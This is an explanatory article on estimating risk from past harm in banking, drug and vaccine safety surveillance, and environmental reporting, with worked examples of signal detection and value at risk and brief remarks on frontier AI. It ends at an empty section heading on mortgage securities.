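# Risk modelling from past harm in finance, public health and environmental regulation, and its use for frontier technology

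## What a risk model has to know

Risk modelling estimates what harm may occur, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Banks use it to decide how much capital to hold against losses, drug regulators to decide whether a medicine is safe enough to test or sell, and environmental agencies to decide how much of a chemical people may breathe or drink. Most estimates start from past harm. Analysts count the losses, illnesses, deaths or spills over a period, divide by the amount of activity that caused them, and use the resulting rate to estimate future harm. When there are few cases to count, they turn to reports of single incidents, theory and specialists' judgment.

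Modelling risk from past harm works best for long-established activities that change slowly. A new drug, a new financial product, a driverless car or a frontier AI system (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day) has little past harm to count, and may cause kinds of harm that nobody has seen yet.

### Hazard, exposure, harm and likelihood

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a toxic solvent, a fall in share prices or a capability of an AI system. Exposure is how much contact people, money or systems have with the hazard, such as doses taken, miles driven or positions held. Harm is the damage that follows, and likelihood is the chance of that damage over a stated period or amount of exposure.

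Hazard and risk are easy to confuse. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrated the difference with an ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on a liner. They wrote this loosely as risk = hazard / safeguards, and concluded that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. Awareness counts as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about the hole around the corner runs less risk than one who does not. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, apply the same distinction to AI. They treat a model's score on a capability test as a proxy for a hazard, and say that an estimate of risk must also account for the attackers, the targets and the path to harm.

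Kaplan and Garrick, who worked on the safety of nuclear plants, defined risk as the answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? For each scenario, meaning a described sequence of steps from a hazard to a harm, the analyst writes down a description s, a probability p and a measure of damage x. The risk is the whole set of these triplets:

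R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), … , (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Strike out the probabilities and what remains is a description of the hazard. An invented chemical depot shows how the set works.

| Scenario | Probability per year | Deaths | Probability per year of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve leak | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0551 |
| Tank fire | 0.005 | 10 | 0.0051 |
| Toxic cloud reaches the town | 0.0001 | 500 | 0.0001 |

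The last column adds up the probabilities, starting from the bottom row. Plotting these totals against the number of deaths gives what Kaplan and Garrick called the risk curve. Engineers often use a simpler measure, the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences, which TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk* gives as a common definition. By that measure, all three scenarios carry the same risk, 0.05 deaths a year, and the depot's total risk is 0.15 deaths a year. Kaplan and Garrick objected that a rare catastrophe and a frequent small accident are "clearly not the same thing at all", and preferred to speak of probability *and* consequence. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still describes risk by the probabilities and consequences of failure scenarios. A known weakness of this approach is that the list of scenarios can never be complete.

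### Records, reports and models

The numbers in such a table come from records, incident reports and models. A record is an attempt to count every event of a given kind. An incident report is one person's or one company's account of an event, so a total built from reports depends on who noticed the events and who had a duty or a reason to report them. A model supplies numbers that nobody has observed, such as the effect of a low dose estimated from the effect of a high one. Banks, health agencies and environmental regulators use all three sources, but they define an adverse event differently.

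For a bank, the event is a loss of money. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, part of the international standard for bank capital, covers losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. The bank records its own losses over ten years, and its supervisor may ask it to sort them into seven types, including internal fraud, external fraud, damage to physical assets, and system failures. This record helps determine how much capital the bank must hold. The standard starts from a figure based on the size of the business, €5.37 billion in the committee's example of a large bank, and compares it with 15 times the bank's average annual losses. That bank's past losses would raise its requirement only if they averaged more than about €358 million a year. National supervisors may switch this adjustment off for every bank in the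 country, so that past losses don't affect the requirement.

In medicine, doctors record harm to patients without first establishing its cause. Under the US rule for drugs in clinical trials, eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, an adverse event is any untoward medical occurrence associated with a drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related". The FDA, the US drug regulator, publishes an international definition that also requires no causal link and includes abnormal laboratory results. The company sponsoring a trial must sort the events seen by the doctors running it. If there is evidence that the drug caused a serious and unexpected reaction, the company has 15 days to tell the FDA and the other investigators, or seven days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. A reaction is unexpected if it is missing from the brochure that investigators receive, or if it is worse or more specific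 than what the brochure lists. For example, liver necrosis is unexpected if the brochure mentions only hepatitis. If there is evidence of a significant new risk, the sponsor ordinarily changes the trial's protocol or what patients learn before they consent.

Environmental regulators often count events that come before harm, such as chemical releases. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Hazardous Substance Designations and Release Notifications* describes the duty to report when a ship or facility releases more than a set quantity of any of about 800 listed substances within 24 hours. In the EPA's training material, these quantities range from one pound to 5,000 pounds. The person in charge must call the National Response Center immediately. Officials then decide whether to respond, and the agency uses the notices to find sites that may need a long clean-up. Releases must be reported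 even if nobody has fallen ill, so a tally of them is closer to a measure of possible exposure than to a measure of harm. The tally also leaves out air emissions from animal waste on farms, which Congress has exempted from reporting.

### Four conditions for a forecast

A record of past events supports a forecast if the recorder counts the hazard, somebody has measured exposure, the process is stationary, and there are enough events. Road deaths in the United States are counted about as well as any harm, but even their record has problems meeting each condition.

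A risk model first needs a list of the events that count as harm. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), from the federal road-safety regulator, is based on a census of fatal crashes. The census counts a death if it involves a motor vehicle on a public trafficway and occurs within 30 days of the crash. It includes all deaths that meet these criteria, whatever their cause, so it captures deaths from a new defect even if nobody foresaw the defect. Lists that sort events by cause handle new kinds of harm less well. In 2022 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision added guidance on where climate-related losses belong among its seven types, since storm damage to a branch and a lawsuit over misdescribed "sustainable" funds fall under different headings.

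A risk model needs a measure of exposure because a count of harms means little until it is divided by exposure to give a rate. In the second quarter of 2020, 9,164 people died on US roads, 29 fewer than a year earlier, but the pandemic had sharply reduced driving, and deaths per 100 million miles rose from 1.09 to 1.43. Over the whole year, according to *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), by the transport research group TRIP, miles driven fell by 11%, deaths rose by 7% and the rate rose by 21%. Rates can also reveal dangers that are hard to see in totals. Motorcyclists were 16% of the dead in 2025, while motorcycles covered 0.7% of the miles, and in 2024 their death rate per mile was 36 times that of people in cars. Published rates for the same period can differ. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*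 puts the rate at 1.02, while *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the non-profit National Safety Council, puts it at 1.12.

Stationarity is the assumption that the process that produced past events will produce future ones in the same way. From 2014 to 2019, the annual US rate of road deaths per 100 million miles driven stayed between 1.08 and 1.19, which seemed stable enough to base a forecast on. But even an analyst who knew in advance exactly how many miles Americans would drive in 2020 would have predicted only about 32,300 deaths using the 2019 rate of 1.11. There were 39,007. The rate jumped between the first and second quarters of 2020 and did not drop below 1.28 until 2023. It then kept falling, so forecasts for those later years based on the 2021 rate would have been too high.

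More years of data would not have helped much. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) argued that being confident that past proportions will persist depends on first judging that whatever one has failed to measure is mere chance. The Basel Committee gives banks a practical version of this warning by treating loss data as most relevant when they are clearly linked to a bank's current business, technology and controls.

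A risk model also needs the number of events behind each percentage. NHTSA estimates that US traffic deaths fell by 4.3% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, from 8,120 to 7,770. They fell by 64% in Alaska and rose by 167% in the District of Columbia, but neither of these changes means much because the counts are so small. Alaska went from 14 deaths to 5, and the District from 3 to 8. If deaths occur independently, a count that averages n will typically differ from that average by about the square root of n. That is about 90 deaths, or 1%, for an average of 8,120, and nearly 4 deaths, or 27%, for an average of 14.

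A newly released technology fails this last test almost by definition. Suppose the makers of a driverless car want to show, from deaths alone, that it is no more dangerous than the average US vehicle in 2025, at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. Even if the car causes no deaths, they would need about 270 million miles of driving. At the average rate, three deaths would be expected over that distance, and the chance of seeing none would be 5%. If the company changes the software halfway, a somewhat different system drove the earlier miles, so stationarity is also in doubt.

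Past rates of harm are a less reliable guide to future rates when people are trying to cause the harm. Touzet and colleagues use the example of an AI system that detects phishing, the fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords. An analyst who treats each attack as an independent trial will underestimate the danger, because attackers learn from their failed attempts. A risk model also needs a measure of exposure and a list of hazards. A manufacturer often knows how much people use its product, but outsiders may not. A new product usually inherits a hazard list drawn up for older products, and a clean record on those hazards is not evidence that the list covers the right ones.

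### Variability, lack of knowledge and Knight's distinction

A risk estimate can be wide because of variability or lack of knowledge. Variability is real difference between cases, such as between motorcyclists and people in cars, and more data will describe it better but not reduce it. Lack of knowledge, which Touzet and colleagues call epistemic uncertainty, shrinks as evidence comes in. A regulator who confuses the two may pay for more research when the need is to protect a group already known to be at high risk, or the reverse.

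Kaplan and Garrick distinguish *frequency*, which is how often something happens in repeated trials, from *probability*, which is a degree of belief that depends on what the observer knows. A man in Los Angeles who didn't know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox would have called it perfectly safe to reach in, while anyone who knew about the snake would not. An analyst can therefore assign probabilities to different possible frequencies, which turns the single risk curve into a family of curves, each with its own degree of confidence.

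Kaplan and Garrick used the example of turbine trips, or shutdowns, at one power plant. Suppose an analyst thinks the true frequency is equally likely to be 0.1 trips a year or one trip a year (real analyses allow a whole range), and the plant then runs for three years without a trip. The chance of this happening is 74% at the lower frequency and 5% at the higher. Bayes' theorem weights the analyst's initial probabilities by these chances, which raises the probability of the lower frequency from 50% to about 94%. The three years without a trip remove much of the uncertainty about this plant but do not change the differences between plants. For those differences, Kaplan and Garrick proposed a separate curve, drawn from the records of all similar plants and used as the starting point for each one.

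Knight doubted that this kind of reasoning works in every case. One can calculate the chances of a fair die from its equal faces. An insurer cannot do that for house fires, but can count fires among many similar houses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because the decision is too unlike any other to group with others. Knight called measurable uncertainty "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for the kind that people cannot measure. An insurer with enough similar houses turns unpredictable fires into a fairly steady annual cost, while the manufacturer has no similar decisions to pool.

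Kaplan and Garrick's position is closer to Knight's than it sounds. They wrote that with too little data, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability", which seems nearly the opposite of his view. But Knight accepted that business people attach degrees of confidence to their estimates and act on them. He objected to treating such a figure as an objective chance, and Kaplan and Garrick did not treat it as one. To them, giving a horse a 0.632 probability of winning means being as confident that it will win as that a number drawn from a well-mixed basket of the numbers 1 to 1,000 will be 632 or lower. The remaining dispute is over how far anyone should rely on such a number, given that a single event can hardly show it to be wrong.

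Knight thought a person's judgment could be partly checked by grouping their judgments across many different situations and seeing how often they were right. He also thought the difference between risk and uncertainty was a matter of degree. No two houses are exactly alike, and hardly any decision is without some precedent, so an analyst can always form a class of similar cases by being loose enough about what counts as similar. For a new technology, the analyst can use data on human-driven cars to assess driverless ones, or data on an older AI model to assess its successor. But the wider the class, the more events it contains and the less relevant each one is to the technology being assessed.

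## Finding unexpected side effects in reports of harm

Medicine regulators have to find harms that nobody had listed when a drug went on sale. Their main tool is spontaneous reporting, in which doctors, patients and manufacturers send in suspected side effects. Regulators then search the pooled reports for a signal, a pattern that suggests a product may cause harm and needs investigation.

Around 1960, many pregnant women took the sedative thalidomide for morning sickness, and it caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Such defects are otherwise so rare that a doctor who saw two or three cases had reason to look for a cause, but most doctors saw one at most, and few countries had an office that compared cases from different doctors. Governments responded by building systems to collect reports of side effects. The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark were the first to set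 up national systems, according to *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*, and the World Health Organization (WHO) started an international programme.

### From a doctor's suspicion to a regulator's decision

Suppose a man develops hepatitis three weeks after starting a new drug. He or his doctor can report it to the regulator. The European Medicines Agency's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) asks for such reports even when it is unclear whether the medicine was responsible or the leaflet already lists the effect. Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard* describes three routes for a report in the United States. The patient or doctor can write directly to the FDA. If they tell the manufacturer instead, it sends the FDA an expedited report when the reaction is serious and missing from the drug's label, and a non-expedited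 report otherwise.

Coders then turn the story into data by choosing a term for the event from MedDRA, an international dictionary of medical terms, and giving each drug a role, such as primary suspect or taken at the same time. Ten reports of the same kind of liver damage form a cluster if coders put them under one term, but may go unnoticed if coders spread them over four.

The same case can also be reported several times, for instance when a doctor adds details later. Awadallah, Irfan and colleagues (2026), in *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, used the FDA's drug reports to study two medicines for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They kept only the latest version of each case, leaving 4,632,365 cases from a little over three years.

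A statistical screen picks out unusual pairs of drug and event, and people review them. In 2025, EMA received nearly 1.8 million reports about medicines already on sale through EudraVigilance, the European database, according to its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Its staff looked in detail at 1,201 potential signals from the database and other sources, such as medical journals. The agency's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year. National regulators had validated 27 of them and EMA 33, so only about 3% of the potential signals that EMA's staff examined in detail reached the committee.

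A signal is only a reason to investigate. The FDA publishes a quarterly list of signals and warns in *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* that a drug's appearance on the list does not mean the agency has found a causal link. After evaluating a signal, the FDA may do nothing, change the label, ask for more data, or have the drug taken off the market.

### The two-by-two table

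The screen has to work without knowing how many people took each drug. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) describes a simple method, using reports from the UK's Yellow Card scheme. For one drug and one event, the analyst sorts all the reports into four groups. The numbers here are invented.

| | Reports that name the event | Reports that don't | Total |
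|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 20 | b = 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 99,500 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the event's share of the drug's reports with its share of all other reports:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (20/400) / (500/100,000) = 0.05 / 0.005 = 10

The event makes up 5% of the drug's reports and 0.5% of the others. If the drug's reports were like everyone else's, about two of the 400 would have named the event, and 20 did. Many analysts prefer the reporting odds ratio (ROR), which compares odds instead of shares:

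ROR = ad/bc = (20 × 99,500) / (380 × 500) ≈ 10.5

The two are close whenever the event is a small share of the reports. Awadallah and colleagues also give the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval around the odds ratio:

exp[ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

In this example, the interval runs from 6.6 to 16.6. It is this wide almost entirely because the smallest count is only 20 reports, and the 100,000 reports on other drugs do little to narrow it.

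Evans and colleagues counted a pair as a signal if it had at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce. In the example it is about 157, and six reports would have been enough to meet all three conditions. A common alternative is to require three cases and a confidence interval wholly above 1.

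Evans and colleagues applied their thresholds to the 15 newly marketed UK drugs with the most reports, and found 481 signals from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were known reactions, which suggests the screen can find real effects. Another 13% probably came from the disease being treated. The remaining 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. The test doesn't show how many of those were real, or how many real reactions the screen missed.

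A better comparison group can remove some of the signals that come from the disease. Most people in the FDA's database do not have cancer, so almost any myeloma drug will seem to be linked with infections and low blood counts. Awadallah and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis, comparing only with other myeloma patients. Chance also produces false signals. They tested 79 kinds of event for an interaction between their two drugs, and calculated that about four would appear as signals by chance. A regulator that screens thousands of drugs against thousands of event terms will get many more false signals.

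### Why a reporting ratio is not a rate of harm

Both ratios divide by a number of reports, but a rate of harm has to be divided by the number of patients who took the drug. Assuming every case in the example reached the regulator, 20 cases would mean a risk of one in 500 if 10,000 people took the drug and one in 50,000 if a million did, yet the ratio would be 10 in both situations.

The PRR can also change when the drug's risk stays the same. Suppose a news story about nausea prompts 400 more reports on the same drug, none of them about the event. The event's share of the drug's reports falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the PRR falls from 10 to 5.

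Something like this probably happened with the COVID-19 vaccines. Gómez López de las Huertas, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines*, compared 4.2 million European reports on these vaccines with 114,000 on 47 other vaccines. Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, is a recognised but very rare side effect of Jcovden, the Janssen vaccine. For Jcovden and the group of nerve disorders that includes Guillain–Barré, the PRR was 1.5 in 2021, below the usual threshold of 2. In 2023, when far fewer people sent in reports, it was 5.4. Over the three years combined, no vaccine reached 2 for any of the neurological conditions. The researchers suggest that the large number of reports, many of them about mild effects and from people outside the health professions, diluted the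 serious ones. Their evidence for this dilution is a moderate correlation across 30 data points, so it is only suggestive.

A low ratio isn't good evidence of safety either. Awadallah and colleagues found fewer reports than expected of several well-known reactions when patients took both myeloma drugs, including low blood counts and a dangerous immune reaction called cytokine release syndrome. They attributed this to the way people report familiar side effects, and warned against concluding that the combination lowers the risk.

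### Most reactions go unreported

Researchers measure under-reporting by searching intensively for drug reactions, for instance in one hospital's records, and then checking how many were reported to the regulator. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Even in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada's national system received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels off.

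An analyst who doesn't know what share of a drug's cases go unreported cannot say much about its risk, even by scaling up the number of reports. Twenty reports represent about 110 cases if 82% are missing, and 1,000 if 98% are missing.

Under-reporting distorts the odds ratio less than it distorts a raw count. Suppose doctors report events of every kind a tenth as often for old drugs as for new ones, and report one kind of event half as often as the rest, whatever the drug. Both factors appear on the top and bottom of ad/bc, so they cancel out. Under-reporting doesn't cancel out when it depends on the particular pair of drug and event. This happens when doctors have heard that a drug may cause an illness, or firmly believe that it does not, so the statistics depend on what doctors already suspect. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*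 (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) was written to update an earlier review, which had found that under-reporting was strongly related to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

A legal duty to report harm doesn't ensure that all harm is reported. US medical device makers have such a duty, yet researchers found at least 12,000 adverse events missing from the FDA's count (Kenner, 2026, *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*). The agency had let some companies submit incomplete, inaccurate and late information.

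### A vaccine and a painkiller

On 31 August 1998, US regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In December, reports began to arrive of vaccinated infants with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. By early July 1999 there were 15 reports. *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (Iskander, Haber and colleagues, 2004) lists four such reports for all other vaccines combined in the previous eight years.

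In *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated how many cases of intussusception to expect by chance. Hospital records from New York showed 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year before the vaccine. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and one week of observation after each dose adds up to about 29,000 years of infant life. At the New York rate, that gives about 15 cases, and the CDC put the range at 14 to 16. The database held 11 comparable cases, fewer than expected by chance, so the number alone was not alarming.

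The CDC was worried anyway, because it knew that many cases never reach the database. The timing was also suspicious, since 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, and 13 had fallen ill after their first dose. Early figures from Minnesota and from a Californian health plan also suggested a higher risk after vaccination, though neither had enough cases to be conclusive. In July 1999 the CDC recommended postponing vaccination until more data came in, and in October the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

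Larger studies then confirmed the link. One compared 429 infants with 1,763 matched controls and found that intussusception was 37 times as likely three to seven days after the first dose as in unvaccinated infants. Another followed 463,277 children and put the figure at 30 times. The vaccine caused about one case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants vaccinated. By the end of 1999 the database held 112 cases that had begun before mid-August, compared with the 15 reports of early July. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) matched the reports against the cases in the two studies and estimated that 47% of cases had reached the database. This was far higher than the median of 6% that Hazell and Shakir found, probably in part because of the publicity.

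Spontaneous reporting succeeded in the RotaShield case, but the case is a weaker example of finding an unexpected harm. In trials before the vaccine was licensed, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, compared with one of 4,633 controls. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the label listed the condition as a possible reaction and officials watched for it from the start.

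Rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller for arthritis, went on sale in 1999, and an estimated 80 million patients took it (Walling, 2005, *Degree of Cardiovascular Risk from Use of Rofecoxib*). A trial submitted to the FDA in June 2000 found heart attacks in 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Many people explained the difference by supposing that naproxen protects the heart. In September 2004 another trial showed more heart attacks and strokes on rofecoxib than on a placebo after 18 months, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug.

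Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, reconstructed what regulators could have known at the time. In the WHO's worldwide database, reports linking rofecoxib to heart attacks crossed the signal threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug's withdrawal. Of the 2,422 such reports the database eventually held, 93% described heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but were reported only afterwards. Patadia and colleagues searched for only three narrow terms, which did not include plain "myocardial infarction", so a broader search might have found earlier reports.

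Patadia and colleagues also examined medical records covering 30 million people in four European countries. Doctors and hospitals record a heart attack whether or not anyone blames a drug for it, and prescriptions show who was exposed. The records showed a signal in the third quarter of 2000, when heart attacks were 4.5 times as frequent during rofecoxib use as without it. The ratio later settled at around 2. The method did not correct for other differences between patients, such as existing heart disease, so part of the early figure may be bias. Even after allowing for a delay of six months to a year before analysts could have had the data, the warning would have come about three years before the drug's withdrawal.

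Judged by the extra harm to each user, rofecoxib should have been the easier case. The trial of 2000 found four extra heart attacks per 1,000 patients compared with naproxen, at least 20 times the excess risk from RotaShield. But what a doctor notices depends heavily on how common the illness is without the product. If p is the risk without the product and e is the extra risk it adds, the product causes this share of the cases among its users:

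e/(p + e)

If a product causes one extra case of an illness per 10,000 users, and the illness otherwise affects one person in 100,000, the product is responsible for 91% of the cases among its users. A doctor who sees one has good reason to suspect the product. If the illness otherwise affects one person in 100, the product is responsible for only 1% of the cases. In the critical days after the first dose of RotaShield, the vaccine was responsible for about 97% of intussusception cases. At a relative risk of 2, about half of the heart attacks among rofecoxib users would have happened anyway, many of them in older patients whose arthritis already put them at higher risk, and doctors could not tell which ones the drug had caused.

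### The FDA's merged database

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform to replace seven older databases. Each year those databases together handled about 6 million reports and cost about $37 million to run. The FDA expects the change to save about $120 million over five years. AEMS opened with reports on drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food, and the agency planned to add medical devices, human food and tobacco by the end of May. The public can now see reports in real time instead of once a quarter.

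Merging the databases makes it easier to search for a harm across different kinds of product, but it does not change the reports. The FDA warns on the system's page that many reports are duplicates or incomplete, that nobody has verified their contents, and that a report does not prove the product caused the event. It also says the reports cannot show how often an event occurs. The disclaimer that users must accept before opening the database, which the law firm Reed Smith reproduces, gives two reasons, possible under-reporting and a lack of information on how many people use each product. *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, from the Association of Immunization Managers, points out that users must also acknowledge that the data alone cannot "compare event rates between products". A larger database does not fix under-reporting or supply the missing usage data.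 Real-time publication could make the ratios harder to interpret if news of a few reports prompts people to send in more of the same kind.

### Harms that the reports miss

The screen's great advantage is that analysts need not name the harm in advance. They can run the same calculation on every drug and every event in the database, and find a pair no one had thought of. But someone must still have suspected a link in each reported case. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* observes that many signals begin with a clinician deciding that an event might be worth reporting. The method works best for illnesses that are rare, striking and quick to appear.

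A new kind of harm may also have no code. In FDA data on medical devices, 14,715 reports between late April and late August 2026 carried the label "Appropriate Device Problem Term/Code Not Available", compared with 12,372 labelled as a computer software problem. The label keeps these reports in the database, but it groups faults that may have nothing in common, so a count of them cannot show that one new fault is spreading. Someone has to read the descriptions, recognise the fault and create a code for it.

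The screen also needs each report to name a suspected product, which goes in the first row of the table. A patient on several drugs may not know which one caused the harm. Awadallah and colleagues found 353 reports that named both of the myeloma drugs they studied, but the dates were too incomplete to confirm that the patients had taken them at the same time. Someone harmed by a contaminated ingredient may not know they were exposed to it. If the ingredient goes into ten brands, its victims may be split among ten tables, with too few in each to reach the threshold. The same difficulty in identifying the source of harm arises with databases of AI incidents.

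Side effects that appear after a long delay are even harder to find. Iskander and colleagues credit the RotaShield finding to an unusual illness that appeared soon after vaccination, at about one case per 10,000 doses. They expected more trouble with disorders that develop slowly, and with much rarer ones such as the paralysis that the oral polio vaccine caused about once in a million doses. Thalidomide did its damage months before anyone could see it, but doctors made the connection because the defects were so unusual. When a treatment causes a common cancer ten years later, doctors have neither an unusual illness nor a short delay to alert them, and there are no cases to report during those ten years.

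## Estimating market losses from past prices

A bank that trades shares and bonds has better data than drug regulators, who seldom know how many people took a drug or how many it harmed. The bank knows what it holds at the end of each day, and for widely traded assets it can look up every daily price change for years back. Its loss forecast therefore depends mainly on stationarity, the assumption that future price changes will follow the same distribution as past ones.

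The usual measure is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio is expected to exceed on only a stated share of days. Banks mostly use 1% and call the result the 99% VaR. Since a 1996 amendment to the Basel capital rules, they have been able to use their own VaR models to set the capital they hold against trading losses. *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data* (Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier, 2008) describes historical simulation as the industry's standard way to calculate VaR.

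### Historical simulation

Suppose a bank holds $60 million of shares and $40 million of government bonds. It looks up how much each price changed on each of the last 500 trading days, about two years, and calculates what today's holdings would have gained or lost each day. It then sorts the 500 results from worst to best. Since 1% of 500 is five, the 99% VaR lies near the fifth-worst result. Here are the five worst days in an invented example.

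| Rank | Change in shares | Change in bonds | Loss on today's holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.0% | +0.5% | $2.80 million |
| 2 | −4.0% | +0.2% | $2.32 million |
| 3 | −3.0% | −0.5% | $2.00 million |
| 4 | −3.5% | +0.6% | $1.86 million |
| 5 | −2.8% | −0.1% | $1.72 million |

The bank's VaR is $1.72 million. The bank didn't have to assume that price changes follow a bell curve, or estimate how shares and bonds move together, because it used the actual changes in both on each past day. Shares fell further on the fourth-worst day than on the third-worst day, but bonds rose and offset part of the loss.

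The bank also doesn't need to have owned these assets for two years. If it sells half its shares tonight, it reruns all 500 days with the new holdings. Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, calls such measures position-based, and contrasts them with measures built from a portfolio's own past returns, which offer no data on a newly bought asset. A large bank may have several million positions, so it simplifies by mapping them to a smaller set of risk factors, such as share indices, exchange rates and bond yields, and applying the past changes in those factors. The bank can therefore calculate a VaR for a new security on its first day, as long as someone decides which existing prices it will behave like.

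Historical simulation gives all 500 days the same weight, so a crash may barely change the VaR. Suppose shares fall by 20% tomorrow while bond prices don't change. The bank loses $12 million, about seven times its VaR. That loss goes to the top of the list and pushes the others down a place. If the bank restores its holdings to the same amounts, and the day that drops out of the 500 was an ordinary one, the new VaR is the old fourth-worst loss, $1.86 million, which is 8% higher than before.

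Something similar would have happened after the stock market crash of 19 October 1987. Pritsker (2001), in *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation*, calculated the VaR of a holding in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from the previous 250 days. The 99% VaR was then the third-worst loss. The crash moved the previous second-worst loss into third place, but that loss was nearly the same size as the one it replaced, so VaR barely changed. For an investor betting against the index, the crash brought a huge profit and VaR did not rise at all, even though a market that has just moved that far is dangerous for investors on either side.

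Pritsker also worked out how often the method misses an increase in risk. He used GARCH, a standard model in which the variance of tomorrow's return, h, depends on today's variance and on the size of today's return, r:

hₜ₊₁ = a₀ + a₁rₜ² + b₁hₜ

If the variance starts at its long-run average, it rises whenever today's price moves by more than one standard deviation in either direction. With normally distributed returns, that happens on about 32% of days. Historical simulation raises the VaR of an unchanged portfolio only after a loss larger than the current VaR, which should happen on 1% of days. So on about 31% of days, risk rises without any increase in the VaR estimate.

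Most of the missed increases are small, but they can accumulate. In one simulated two-year run for the British pound, the true VaR was between 40% and 100% above the estimate for about ten weeks. Pritsker could measure these errors because he had generated the data himself and knew the true risk, which nobody knows for real prices. Banks kept the method because it tended to do better in practice than an alternative that tracked volatility closely but assumed a bell curve. The alternative did better in the simulations, but real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve allows.

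### Counting the days when losses exceed the estimate

Banks and their supervisors check value at risk (VaR) estimates with a backtest, which compares each day's estimate with the next day's result. A day with a loss larger than VaR is called an exceedance. A correct 99% VaR should produce about 2.5 exceedances in 250 trading days.

The Basel Committee sorts the results into three zones. With up to four exceedances in 250 days, a bank faces no penalty. With five to nine, it must hold more capital because the rules multiply its VaR by a larger number. At ten or more, supervisors presume that the model is wrong. If exceedances occur independently, a correct model has an 11% chance of reaching five and about a 0.03% chance of reaching ten. The test often misses moderately bad models. If losses exceed VaR on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the bank still has a 44% chance of four exceedances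 or fewer.

The count also leaves out when the exceedances occurred. An accurate VaR adjusts when markets become more dangerous, so exceedances should be scattered at random. In Pritsker's simulations, losses exceeded the historical-simulation VaR on about 1.5% of days, which looks tolerable, even though the estimates were wrong for weeks at a time. Testing for clusters of exceedances is of limited help because exceedances are so rare. Pritsker calculated that such a test might need 37 years of daily data to detect the fault in a version of the method that gives recent days more weight.

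Real banks showed the same pattern in the 2008 financial crisis. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) is based on confidential daily figures from five large US banks, from the early 2000s through the crisis. Three of the banks used standard historical simulation. Over the whole period, four of the five had exceedance rates statistically indistinguishable from the correct 1%.

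But nearly all the exceedances came after the start of June 2007. Before then most of the banks had hardly any, and their average VaR was roughly double the loss they exceeded on 1% of days. Some of this caution was accidental, because the banks included fees and interest in their daily profits but left them out of VaR. During the crisis, the banks' estimates took months to catch up with the markets. Losses exceeded VaR on 2.7% to 4% of days at three banks, 5% at a fourth, and 10%, or about 25 days a year, at the fifth.

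O'Brien and Szerszen also applied GARCH models to each bank's daily profits and losses. The GARCH models still produced too many exceedances in the crisis, but fewer than the banks' own models, and the exceedances did not cluster. A bank could not simply switch to this approach, because a model of total profit cannot identify which positions are dangerous. The GARCH models also overreacted to large one-day losses.

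### Mortgage securities and the history of other bonds

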